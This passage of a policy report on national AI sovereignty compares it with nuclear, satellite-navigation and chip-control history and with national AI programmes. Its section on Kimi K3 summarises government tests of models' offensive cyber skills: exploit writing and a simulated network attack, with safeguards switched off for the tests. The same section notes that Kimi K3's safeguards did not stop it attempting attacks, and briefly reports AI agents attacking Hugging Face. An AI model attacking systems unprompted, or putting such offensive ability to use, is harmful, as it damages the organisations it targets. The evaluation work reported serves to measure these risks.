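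Moscow sometimes proposed limited forms of inspection, although the US State Department's *U2 Incident* describes its refusal as part of a Soviet policy of rejecting international inspections in any form. Boulden notes that Moscow had proposed ground observation posts two months earlier, and it later offered a few inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests. Khrushchev withdrew that offer in July 1963, according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*. American and British negotiators then accepted a partial ban that needed no inspectors. It covered tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but left underground tests legal, because instruments could not reliably detect them from abroad.

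Refusing Open Skies protected Soviet secrets only briefly. American U-2 spy planes began photographing the country in July 1956, less than a year after the summit.

### Britain after the McMahon Act

British scientists helped build the first atomic bombs, and their government expected the partnership to continue. The US Congress ended it in August 1946 with the McMahon Act, which banned the sharing of nuclear information even with close allies. Brown notes that passing on "restricted data", which included civilian information, was punishable by death.

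On 8 January 1947 a small committee of British ministers decided to develop an atomic bomb. The UK Government's *What's the Context?* (2022) reports that the country could not afford it and that the ministers responsible for spending were not at the meeting. A former official recalled on television in 1982 that Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin had said "we've got to have the bloody Union Jack on top of it". This remark is the best-known explanation for the decision, but the minutes record Bevin's views in more measured terms. Six weeks before the meeting, Prime Minister Clement Attlee had written to Bevin that they should not let the Americans think Britain could not manage without them. Britain also had no formal American security guarantee, since NATO was founded two years later.

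Britain began planning for a bomb before the McMahon Act ended its chance to share in the American effort. Brown dates contingency plans for producing plutonium to September 1945, eleven months before the act, and ministers formally decided to build the bomb five months after it. Britain tested its first bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. Building the weapon alone had made Britain a more useful partner, and the United States resumed nuclear cooperation in 1958.

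Britain then chose to depend on the United States again. In 1960 Washington offered it Skybolt, a missile that would have kept British bombers effective for longer. In December 1962 President Kennedy told Prime Minister Harold Macmillan at Nassau that he was cancelling American production because of rising costs and delays. Kennedy offered to split the remaining development costs equally, then suggested a different missile, but Macmillan declined both and obtained Polaris, a submarine-launched missile. Under the American Presidency Project's *Joint Statement Following Discussions With Prime Minister Macmillan*, Britain would build the submarines and warheads and assign them to NATO, except when "supreme national interests" were at stake.

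Time's *The Allies After Nassau* put Britain's spending on Skybolt at $28 million and the expected cost of the submarines at perhaps another $1 billion. It reported that some Conservative members of parliament feared Britain might eventually have no strike force of its own. The exception in the Nassau agreement gave Britain the right to fire the missiles for its own purposes, but Britain still relied on the United States to supply them. Polaris was a good outcome for a country that had just lost its planned weapon, though Britain had the advantage of already making its own warheads.

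### De Gaulle's refusal of Polaris

Kennedy offered France terms that American officials called "similar". According to Time's *France The Cautious Amorist*, the terms could not be identical without drastic changes to US law, because French warheads weighed twice as much as Polaris could carry and France would probably need help to make them small enough.

President Charles de Gaulle gave his answer at a press conference on 14 January 1963, reproduced in English in *Political union of Europe* (von Merkatz, 1964). He said the missiles would be useless to France because it had neither the submarines nor suitable warheads, and by the time it did, it would probably have its own missiles. He also refused to put French forces under foreign command. France might keep a theoretical right to take them back in an emergency, but he doubted it could pull them out of an integrated force during a nuclear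 war without paralysing them.

De Gaulle's deeper objection was that the American guarantee to defend Europe had become uncertain. Once Soviet nuclear weapons could reach the United States, he said, nobody could know whether or how far Americans would use their own on Europe's behalf, and only a war could have settled his doubt.

France already had a nuclear programme when de Gaulle refused American missiles, having tested a bomb in February 1960. Its first missile submarine entered service in 1971, more than three years after Britain's first Polaris patrol. The refusal delayed France's submarine force relative to Britain's but gave France control over its missile supply.

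### China's break with Soviet assistance

In 1957 the Soviet Union promised China a short-range missile and a prototype atomic bomb, according to the Nuclear Museum. Soviet specialists went to Beijing in June 1958 to explain how to make a nuclear weapon. A year later, the Soviet Communist Party told its Chinese counterpart that it would not hand over the prototype or the design data.

The Wilson Center's *Letter from the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee* (1959) gives the official reason for withholding the bomb design from China. Moscow was negotiating a ban on nuclear tests and feared that Western governments would wreck the talks if they learned of the transfer. Moscow also said that China did not yet need the design, because it would take at least two more years to produce the nuclear material for a bomb, and that Soviet nuclear weapons would protect every socialist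 country in the meantime.

The test-ban talks may not have been the only reason the Soviet Union withheld the bomb. Shen and Xia argue in *Between aid and restriction*, using Chinese and Russian archives, that the 1958 Taiwan Strait crisis had unnerved Soviet leaders. The letter does not mention Taiwan, but a government worried that its ally might start a war would have had a reason to withhold the bomb whether or not the talks succeeded.

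China rejected the partial test ban that the Soviet Union signed in 1963 and proposed the complete destruction of nuclear weapons instead, according to the *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs). After its first nuclear test, China called the treaty a fraud designed to preserve the monopoly of three nuclear powers in the *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (Wilson Center, 1964).

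Prestige also mattered. According to Sinha's *Brief Analysis of the propagandist statements on disarmament and nuclear-free zone* (1964), Foreign Minister Chen Yi told Japanese journalists in October 1963 that nuclear weapons were the mark of a first-class power. Sinha, an Indian official writing just over a year after a war with China, had reason to choose unflattering quotations. He also reports that a Chinese spokesman angrily rejected the claim that socialist countries depended on Soviet nuclear power for their survival.

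The last Soviet nuclear advisers left China by August 1960. Shen considers their departure a significant setback that came too late to stop the programme, because Soviet help had already given China a nuclear industry. China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964, a little over five years after the letter.

Britain and China were both interested in building their own bomb before they lost foreign help. Mao Zedong approved a Chinese weapons programme in January 1955, and British officials made contingency plans before the McMahon Act, although ministers did not commit themselves until after it. Losing that help therefore removed the cheaper way of getting what each government already wanted, much as the June 2026 access suspension strengthened an existing movement for AI sovereignty. Both countries also built on earlier cooperation, Britain with scientists who had worked in the American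 programme and China with factories that Soviet engineers had helped to plan.

Unlike Britain, China had a supplier, the Soviet Union, that cited a safety agreement with the United States as its reason for withholding help. A country that depends on American AI could worry that an agreement between Washington and Beijing would lead the United States to withhold help in the same way.

### BeiDou, Galileo and a disputed story

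China and Europe faced a similar problem with the American Global Positioning System (GPS). The US armed forces operate GPS, and until May 2000 they deliberately made its civilian signal less accurate than the military one.

A popular account traces BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system, to the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1996. A retired Chinese colonel told the *South China Morning Post* in 2009 that the army had lost track of two missiles fired near Taiwan, probably because the United States had interfered with GPS. He called it an unforgettable humiliation and said it led China to build its own system.

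The incident cannot have started the programme, which was already under way. The Chinese scientist Chen Fangyun had proposed a two-satellite navigation system in 1983, and work on the first BeiDou system began in 1994, according to the government's own history. The United States has not confirmed any interference, and missiles can miss for many other reasons. If the incident did happen, it may have persuaded Chinese commanders to support a larger system.

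The European Commission made the case for Galileo, a European satellite navigation system, in 1999, citing both the risk of relying on a foreign military system and the commercial value of a European one. In 2000 the United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal, and in 2007 it announced that future GPS satellites would be unable to degrade it. Europe continued with Galileo anyway. This is consistent with Europeans doubting that an American promise would last, but their space companies also wanted the contracts.

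American officials at first opposed Galileo, partly because its signals might interfere with military GPS. In 2004 the United States and the European Union agreed on compatible signals, so an ordinary phone can now use both systems. Galileo gave Europe the ability to manage without GPS, but Europe kept using it. When Galileo failed for about a week in July 2019, users' receivers fell back on GPS and other systems.

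### States that chose not to build

Kennedy hoped that offers like the one at Nassau would discourage other countries from building nuclear weapons. In a French record of a conversation with him (CVCE, 2001), the French speaker doubted that they would and predicted that other European powers, beginning with Germany, would seek their own weapons. But six years after de Gaulle's press conference, West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and bars most of its members from having nuclear weapons.

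| State | Move towards a weapon | Protection | Pressure or reason to stop | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | Talks on joint work with France and Italy, 1957–58 | NATO, with American nuclear weapons on German soil | A 1954 promise not to make them, and pressure from allies | Ratified the treaty in 1975 |
| Sweden | Research from the 1940s to the 1960s | No formal ally | Competition with conventional forces for money, and a divided governing party | Ratified in 1970 |
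| South Korea | Secret programme in the early 1970s | Alliance with the United States and American troops | American threats to the alliance and to finance for reactors | Ratified in 1975 and cancelled a French reprocessing plant in 1976 |
| Japan | Official studies in the late 1960s | Alliance with the United States | Cost, diplomatic damage and public opposition after Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Ratified in 1976 |

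American protection does not explain which states built nuclear weapons. West Germany, South Korea, Japan and France all had it, but only France built them. China built a bomb despite a Soviet promise of protection. Sweden gave up pursuing one without a formal promise from anyone, although Swedish planners may have expected American help in a war.

Dependence on an ally sometimes kept a state from acting independently. South Korea began a secret nuclear weapons programme after the United States withdrew one of its two army divisions in 1971, which made the American security guarantee look less reliable. But South Korea still depended too much on American forces and finance to defy Washington for long. A country that relies on American chips could find it similarly hard to build an AI capability that Washington opposed.

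Japan signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it still has reprocessing technology, a large stock of plutonium and capable rockets, so it could probably build a weapon much faster than a country starting from nothing. This capability reduces the harm Japan would suffer if it lost US protection, without requiring a full weapons programme. An older open-weight model kept as a fallback similarly reduces the harm from losing access to another country's frontier AI.

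Ukraine's experience shows the risk of relying on weaker promises. In 1994 it agreed to transfer the Soviet warheads on its territory to Russia in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders. Russia broke that promise in 2014 and again in 2022. Ukraine never independently controlled the weapons, because Moscow held the launch codes, so it is unclear how much protection it gave up. But a government considering an assurance of AI access would notice that Ukraine received no commitment to defend it by force.

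### Security, domestic politics and prestige

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared three explanations in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996). In his security model, a government builds the bomb because it faces a threat it cannot otherwise deter. In his domestic politics model, scientists, military officers or politicians promote the bomb because it serves their own interests. In his norms model, having or renouncing the weapon expresses what kind of state a country wants to be.

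Sagan warns that the security explanation is easy to overuse. Leaders have an interest in presenting their decisions as necessary for national security, and historians can usually find a threat that appeared at about the right time. His main example is India, which conducted its first nuclear test in 1974, ten years after China's. He argues that if the Chinese threat had been decisive, India would have responded with an urgent weapons programme. Instead, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi and a small circle of scientists and advisers decided on the test when her popularity was low, and the test raised it.

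The other cases rarely fit one model. China's 1964 statement and Chen Yi's remarks to journalists give security and prestige as reasons for the same programme. A comparison published by the British Academy lists prestige, influence in Washington and the contribution to Western deterrence among Britain's reasons. West Germany faced the same Soviet threat as France and relied on the same ally, so de Gaulle's security argument cannot fully explain why only France built a bomb. But West Germany was less free to choose, because its allies had accepted its rearmament on condition that it not make nuclear weapons.

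Norms can also favour restraint. In the 1950s a nuclear weapon had looked like the mark of a modern power, but Swedish and Japanese politicians came to treat renouncing nuclear weapons as part of their countries' reputation.

The models matter for AI because they imply different remedies. If a government wants a national AI system because it fears being cut off from foreign ones, a believable promise of access should reduce the demand. The promise would have much less effect if the project's main supporters are domestic companies seeking subsidies or a ministry seeking a larger budget. If the motive is prestige, a seat on the body that writes the rules might work better than more access or a stronger guarantee.

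### India's objection and a treaty for AI chips

The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five that qualify are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members must renounce nuclear weapons and accept inspections to verify that they have done so. The five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline and does not require them to accept the same inspections.

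India refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, arguing that it made an unequal order permanent. In 1998, after India had tested more weapons, the politician Jaswant Singh called this order "nuclear apartheid". India had made a similar complaint in 1996 about the proposed ban on all nuclear tests. According to Hinman's *Call for nuclear test ban treaty*, India criticised the United States, France and Britain for pressing developing countries to sign while refusing to set a timetable for destroying their own stockpiles.

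India's objection to the inequality of the Non-Proliferation Treaty was also convenient, because India wanted to keep its nuclear options open. It had lost a war to China in 1962 and had failed to obtain satisfactory guarantees from the nuclear powers. Its refusal to join therefore does not show how much the inequality alone mattered. Most governments disliked the inequality but joined, and they received help with civilian nuclear energy and some assurance that their neighbours would not build bombs. Only India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan have never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

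Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes a comparable regime for AI in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to a country unless it met the safety standards of an international agency. They would build up to this in stages:

1. A registry would record the owner of each advanced chip.
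2. Random audits would check whether anyone had diverted chips to another buyer.
3. New chips would have security features, such as a way to verify their location.
4. Exporters would withhold chips from countries outside the system.

The regime would need few participants because many steps in making the most advanced AI chips have only one to three suppliers worldwide. It would also leave most of the chip trade alone, since Belfield estimates that these chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. He expects the threat of being cut off to work because buyers cannot stockpile enough chips to last. If chips' energy efficiency doubled every two years, a country cut off for six years would be using chips an eighth as efficient as the newest ones.

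Belfield acknowledges that critics could call this divide unfair, as they did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that large importers such as the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia might resent it. His proposal is fairer than the treaty in that it has no cut-off date, so any country could qualify by adopting the standards and could regain access after a violation.

But India's objection would apply again when exporters enforced the rules. If the agency found that an Emirati data centre had broken them, exporters could stop selling it chips. If it found an American developer at fault, it is hard to see who would cut off supplies to the United States. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could in principle, because they control essential parts of the supply chain, but all three rely on Washington for their security. China might also be outside the agency, which Belfield thinks would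 probably consist of American allies at first. Other governments could then reasonably see the safety standards as a condition of trading with one bloc.

A fairer agreement would need inspectors in American and allied data centres from the beginning, and would give importers a vote on the standards and a right of appeal. It could also promise chips to every country that complied, as countries were promised civilian nuclear technology under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. These terms would address much of the complaint about inequality, but the United States would have to accept the kind of international oversight it has been rejecting. Importers like Singapore get less under current American licensing rules, because meeting an agreed safety standard does not exempt a country from them.

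India's later experience may also encourage other countries to stay out of cooperative agreements. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters gave it an exemption that allowed civilian nuclear trade, even though it had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty or given up its weapons.

### How far AI resembles the bomb

Belfield compares training a model to enriching uranium, since both require a scarce input and large facilities. The comparison is much weaker after training, because anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost, while plutonium cannot be copied. This makes limited independence easier than it was for China, which needed years to produce nuclear material after losing Soviet help. It also makes the spread of models harder to control. Belfield proposes controlling the chips, though he accepts that this would matter less if developers learned to train advanced models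 with much less computing power.

A nuclear weapon stays useful for decades. De Gaulle admitted that the French force would be far smaller than the superpowers', but argued that its ability to kill millions would still influence an aggressor. An old AI model may be good enough to translate documents or check tax returns, but much less help against an attacker with a newer one. Britain and China each needed more than five years to test a bomb after deciding to proceed alone. A country that took five years to match today's best AI model would have one several generations behind the frontier.

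Satellite navigation is in some ways a closer comparison to AI than nuclear weapons are, because it has widespread civilian uses. Sweden could renounce nuclear weapons and keep its nuclear power stations, but a country that gave up developing advanced AI would depend on others for a technology that its hospitals and businesses might use every day, as they already use GPS. One difference is that a second navigation system can serve the whole world at little extra cost per user, whereas each additional AI user requires more computing power.

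Attlee's ministers could secretly commit Britain to building an atomic bomb, but because private companies develop AI, a government that wants a national model usually has to attract engineers and investors who could go elsewhere. Private suppliers also have a commercial reason to keep serving foreign customers, though they can do so only while their own governments allow it. The American government laboratories that the McMahon Act closed to Britain had no such incentive.

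A promise of access to AI is easier to test than a nuclear guarantee. Only a war could have shown de Gaulle whether the United States would risk its cities for Paris, whereas a ministry that uses a foreign model can see every day whether the service still works, including during a trade dispute. An American promise of access could therefore become more believable over time, although years of reliable service would not show what Washington would do in a war it opposed.

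## What independent AI capability costs and how much independence it brings

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no state other than the United States and China is on a credible path to training frontier models alone, and even those two rely on foreign suppliers for parts of their chips. A government that wants independent control has to choose which parts of an AI system to pay for and decide how it would manage if a foreign company or government withheld the rest.

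### Who holds the chips and the money

AI compute is very concentrated, though the exact shares depend on how researchers count. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates by a research organisation that tracks the industry, finds that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself. CSET's figures of 75 and 15 per cent match an older Epoch AI count of chip clusters in May 2025. Smuggling makes China's share especially uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, but the plausible range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that researchers use as a unit of computing power.)

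Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also finds that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, if a country bought the same amount of compute every year, its share of new supply would fall by 60 per cent after one year and by 84 per cent after two.

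*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a proposal published by an Oxford research centre, gives the most explicit projection of training costs. It takes the 2025 costs of two models from the American developer xAI and projects them forward at past growth rates of 2.4 times a year for training runs and 1.9 times a year for clusters.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
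|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.2 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| One leading compute cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

The figures for a training run cover hardware and electricity but not researchers' pay, and Abecassis and colleagues warn that the method is unreliable. A small change in the growth rate greatly changes the projected cost. Woodward and Rogoyski cite cost growth of 3.5 times a year since 2020, and at that rate the 2028 run would cost about $21 billion.

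A developer also pays for failed experiments and for the next model. The Economist reported in July 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had each raised well over $100 billion, and it considers any effort that spends much less not credible. It predicts that a state-backed attempt to catch up would be "doomed", citing Quaero, a failed Franco-German rival to Google. Quaero alone is weak evidence, since governments also built the satellite navigation systems Galileo and BeiDou. But a frontier model needs a costly successor almost immediately, while a navigation satellite stays useful for years.

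### Five ways to reduce dependence

The options differ in what they cost and in who can still stop the state from using AI.

| Option | Cost | Delay | Capability | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train at the frontier | Billions of dollars a year, and rising | Years to build data centres and a team | Equal to the leaders', if it succeeds | Imported chips and scarce researchers |
| Follow closely | A fraction of the leaders' spending, rising with it | A chosen lag, such as 16 months | That of an earlier frontier model | Imported chips, and methods the leaders reveal |
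| Run open weights at home | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Months to set up | Close to the frontier for some tasks | The publisher's next release, and replacement chips |
| Pool resources | A share of frontier costs | Negotiation, then construction | Possibly near the frontier | Imported chips and partners' consent |
| Hold something producers need | Little for a state that already has it | Decades for one that does not | The leaders' own models, while the bargain holds | The producer state's decision |

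**Following closely** is cheaper because methods improve. Woodward and Rogoyski report that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If cost falls in proportion, a developer that waited 16 months could match a $1.2 billion run from 2026 for about $300 million, and a $6.6 billion run from 2028 for about $1.7 billion. A follower can therefore match an old model cheaply, but staying a fixed distance behind costs a constant fraction of the price of a frontier run, which more than doubles each year.

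Abecassis and colleagues argue against this strategy because the leaders earn most of the revenue and can reinvest it, while the follower's whole economy works with less efficient tools and its government has to keep paying subsidies. China's record only partly supports this argument. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, yet they produce some of the best open-weight models. However, they may be relying on the leaders' models to do so. The Decoder suggests that distillation from stronger models may explain why a recent Chinese model does worse on difficult cyber tasks than on other tasks. A follower that learns through distillation depends on others to keep building stronger models and to leave them accessible.

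**Holding something producers need** lets a state use the best models without building any. The Economist's examples are Taiwan's chip factories, South Korea's memory technology and the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, sees similar potential in Australia's minerals and renewable energy. Other countries have these too, though, while no other company makes machines as advanced as ASML's. A state with no such asset could offer land and power for data centres in return for access to the same models Americans get, or become a customer large enough that American developers lobby on its behalf.

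These assets took decades to build, and they work best for a state that also has something to fall back on during a dispute.

### Kimi K3 as a test of the open-weight fallback

For most governments, that fallback would be an open-weight model. The best measurements of how well one would perform concern cyber operations. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, matches each open model to an older closed model with similar performance and compares their release dates. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, matched closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. Open models from the first nine months of 2025 had lagged by six to ten months.

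These figures cover only cyber skills. They measure how long open models took to match earlier models, so they cannot show whether open models will match the newest ones as quickly. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had recorded.

A more demanding test followed in July. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and TechInformed reports that it later published the weights under its own custom licence. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model within a week. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests:

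- ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to write code that exploits each one, and it earns credit for partial progress. The most serious result is to run any code the attacker chooses.
- "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Each model started with access to the network and had ten attempts.

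| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws exploited to run any code, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 0 | 6 and 7 for the two most reliable |

Kimi K3 was thus better than any earlier open-weight model but much worse than the leading models. By a standard calculation, one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.3 to 45 per cent, so the average number of steps and the 41 flaws are better evidence of the gap. The simulated network was also easier to attack than a real one, because nobody was defending it, suspicious actions had no consequences, and the designers had deliberately left a route through.

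The comparison understates Kimi K3's value to a foreign government in one respect. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A ministry testing its own network might therefore get more help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger American model that refuses the task. Hugging Face used open-weight models to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July, according to The Decoder.

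A state that has the weights of a model this large also needs the hardware to run it. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips working together. Epoch AI puts the price of a current Nvidia chip at roughly $40,000, so the chips for one installation would cost about $2.6 million before networking, buildings and electricity. A national government can afford that, but many individual agencies could not and would have to share an installation.

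Falling back on open-weight models can also become a diplomatic problem. In July 2026, Washington was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies argued publicly that defenders need open models, while OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that governments should store the weights themselves and keep enough machines to run them, because a download site can close as easily as a provider's service.

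### A layered strategy for states that cannot build frontier models

Woodward and Rogoyski combine this fallback with several other measures. They recommend at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer states, and one open-weight model that staff regularly practise switching to. Their rough costs show how much cheaper this is than frontier training:

- domestic machines to run open or licensed models for government and essential services, for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars
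- adapted models for national languages and important fields, for less than $10 million each
- independent testing and trained staff, for tens of millions of dollars a year
- laws to control data and audit AI systems, at modest cost

They also want governments to negotiate access guarantees, share regional computing centres and fix basic security problems. They argue that a government with little money would almost certainly gain more security today from better passwords and faster software updates than from training a model.

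Britain is following much of this plan. Its public AI computing capacity grew from about 2 to 21 exaFLOPS (billions of billions of operations per second) within a year of a January 2025 plan. But its main AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, uses about 5 megawatts, while a leading training cluster uses about 130 to 180 megawatts. Woodward and Rogoyski say Britain is buying the ability to run and judge models, and the government does not claim in its official documents to be buying parity.

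This strategy would reduce the harm from a withdrawal like the one in June 2026, but not prevent it. It protects services that an older model can perform, but the state would still have to negotiate for anything that needs the newest one.

### The Oxford blueprint

Abecassis and colleagues think middle-sized economies can do better by working together. They call these countries "AI bridge powers" because each has talent, data and computing capacity, but too little to sustain frontier development alone. The economic argument is that the cost of running a model grows with the number of users, but the cost of training it does not. Ten countries could therefore split the cost of training one model without making it less useful to any of them.

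Under the plan, members would build a few core facilities and connect other data centres to them. Members could contribute money, machines, data or staff, and would receive rights to use the resulting models. Appointed leaders would make daily decisions so that governments would not have to agree on each one. The partnership would also favour research where spending matters less, and sell models reliable enough for industries that cannot trust existing ones.

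The computing capacity available to pool is small. In the database used in the plan, the United States had clusters equivalent to 1,079,000 H100s in October 2025, and the rest of the G7 together had 79,000, about 7 per cent as much. The plan relies heavily on European "gigafactories" that do not exist yet.

Money may be less of an obstacle than one analysis suggests. According to that analysis, no bridge power could sustain a frontier programme alone without something like a wartime economy. Yet its estimate for a leading cluster in 2028, $20.6 billion, is less than half a per cent of yearly output for an economy of $5 trillion, roughly the size of Germany's. The difficulty is paying for new clusters and training runs every year while hiring people who already know how to use them.

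Their evidence on talent is also weaker than it looks. They report that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That total includes people who left years ago for American laboratories, and citations do not measure skill at running a very large training project. High pay and a public mission might bring some of them home, but a government could not count on recruiting all 87.

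A successful partnership would hold its own weights, so Washington could not switch its models off. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that it would still need American chips. Members would also depend on each other. A country without a core facility might have a contractual right to the next model but still have to rely on another member to deliver it, although it would keep its copies of the finished weights.

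### What national programmes have built

Government announcements often combine spending at home, investment abroad and private money that has not arrived. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in which the United Arab Emirates and Japan account for over two-thirds of disclosed investment. About 70 per cent of the projects have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American.

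*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares companies that sell "sovereign" AI with the twentieth-century Western oil companies that held exclusive rights in the Middle East. A host government could own the territory while a foreign company controlled oil production. The comparison has limits, since AI companies claim to bring a resource instead of extracting one, but it supports the practical test of measuring how much technology and skill passes to the host country.

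| Programme | Chips | Weights and updates | Data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Domestic designs with some foreign parts, and American chips | Chinese companies | Mostly domestic |
| France and the EU | Imported | Mistral for its own models | Public European sites, alongside American cloud companies |
| South Korea | Imported AI chips, many with Korean memory | Korean companies for national models | Domestic sites |
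| India | Imported | Sarvam and others for national models | Domestic sites, some with foreign finance |
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | American, on American conditions | Local developers for Falcon and Arabic models | Local sites with American partners |
| Russia | Imported, despite sanctions | Russian companies, some building on Chinese weights | Domestic |

#### China

China's developers train competitive models and decide when to update them, so no foreign government can withdraw them. China's weakness is hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much slower, so their total computing power will be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's.

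Even that output depends on foreign parts. Huawei's leading 2025 chip contained processors made in Taiwan and memory from South Korea, according to a teardown. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of these parts in 2026. With Chinese memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028. Production would improve after that, but each chip would still be three or four years behind Nvidia's in 2030.

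Huawei has a large working data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, but its estimated capacity is 7 per cent that of Colossus 2, the biggest American site. Chinese chips also have unreliable software, so Epoch AI expects developers to prefer Western chips for training when they can get them. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, but Tech Buzz China, in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, treats the claim as still needing technical scrutiny. If it is true, China can already train large models without American chips, though not as many as American developers can.

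#### France and the European Union

France, unlike most countries, has a company that trains models and controls their updates, Mistral. The Economist calls it Europe's best model maker, and Abecassis and colleagues describe its models as somewhat below the frontier but far cheaper to develop. France has also sought partnerships with the UAE and India to share infrastructure, according to Yew and colleagues.

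The EU's InvestAI programme aims to mobilise €200 billion, some of it for four or five gigafactories with about 100,000 chips each. Five would have about 500,000 chips in total, fewer than the 550,000 that Woodward and Rogoyski attribute to Colossus 2 alone. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer, which is already running, has 24,000. European industrial electricity costs about twice as much as American, which raises the price of every training run. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that Europe will have only around 5 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2031, even after years of building.

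#### South Korea

Yew and colleagues report that an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4 encouraged efforts to build Korean models. GPT-4 told users that Japan and South Korea dispute the ownership of Dokdo, a group of islets that Seoul regards as indisputably Korean. This motive had little to do with the risk of being cut off from foreign models. A government could get a model that states its own position by adapting an open-weight one, without paying for frontier training. In 2025 South Korea's science ministry nevertheless began a competition among five domestic teams to build large national models.

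South Korea has invested billions without matching the leading American or Chinese models, according to the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, which says the same of France, the UAE, Japan, India and Switzerland. South Korea's memory-chip makers give it more influence over foreign suppliers than its models do. Its new data centres wait about three and a half years for a grid connection, compared with two in the United States, The Economist reports. That delay is a serious disadvantage when global chip sales are growing 2.5 times a year.

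#### India

India concentrates on using AI. Sarvam, a developer with government support, trains models on Indian languages, and clinics and schools already use them. India controls these models, but foreign companies supply the chips. A supercomputer set up there in 2026 uses American chips and Emirati funding. This approach gives India working services and local expertise at a modest cost, but India still depends on others for frontier models and more computing hardware.

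#### The Gulf states

The UAE has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI since early 2024, including in projects abroad. It has developed Falcon, a family of open-weight models that it can run and change without anyone's permission. Its planned five-gigawatt campus with the United States, by contrast, relies on American chips, and in return for them the UAE accepted export controls and limits on its work with China (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, 2026). The campus would cost almost $200 billion at Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate of nearly $40 billion per gigawatt, so most of it is still an ambition.

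Saudi Arabia's state company HUMAIN plans to spend over $100 billion and reach 2,200 megawatts of data-centre capacity. Much of this is a target too, and the plan also involves accepting American rules. Both countries will have large data centres on their own land but will need the US government's approval to fill them with new chips.

#### Russia

Russia comes closest to pursuing independence because it has little choice. Since 2022, American and allied export controls have prevented it from legally buying advanced AI chips. The bank Sberbank and the internet company Yandex train their own models, but others save money by starting with Chinese ones. T-Bank built its T-pro model on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen and now depends on a Chinese company to release a better base model. Catching up this way is awkward for a government that treats critical dependence on foreign systems as a threat to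 sovereignty.

### Owning a model or having reliable options

Song and colleagues, writing for the Tony Blair Institute, say governments cannot maximise control, capability and policy coherence at once. A state may have to choose between using worse domestic models and accepting foreign terms to get the best ones. They think most countries should secure access to frontier AI and build strength in a few areas where other countries need them.

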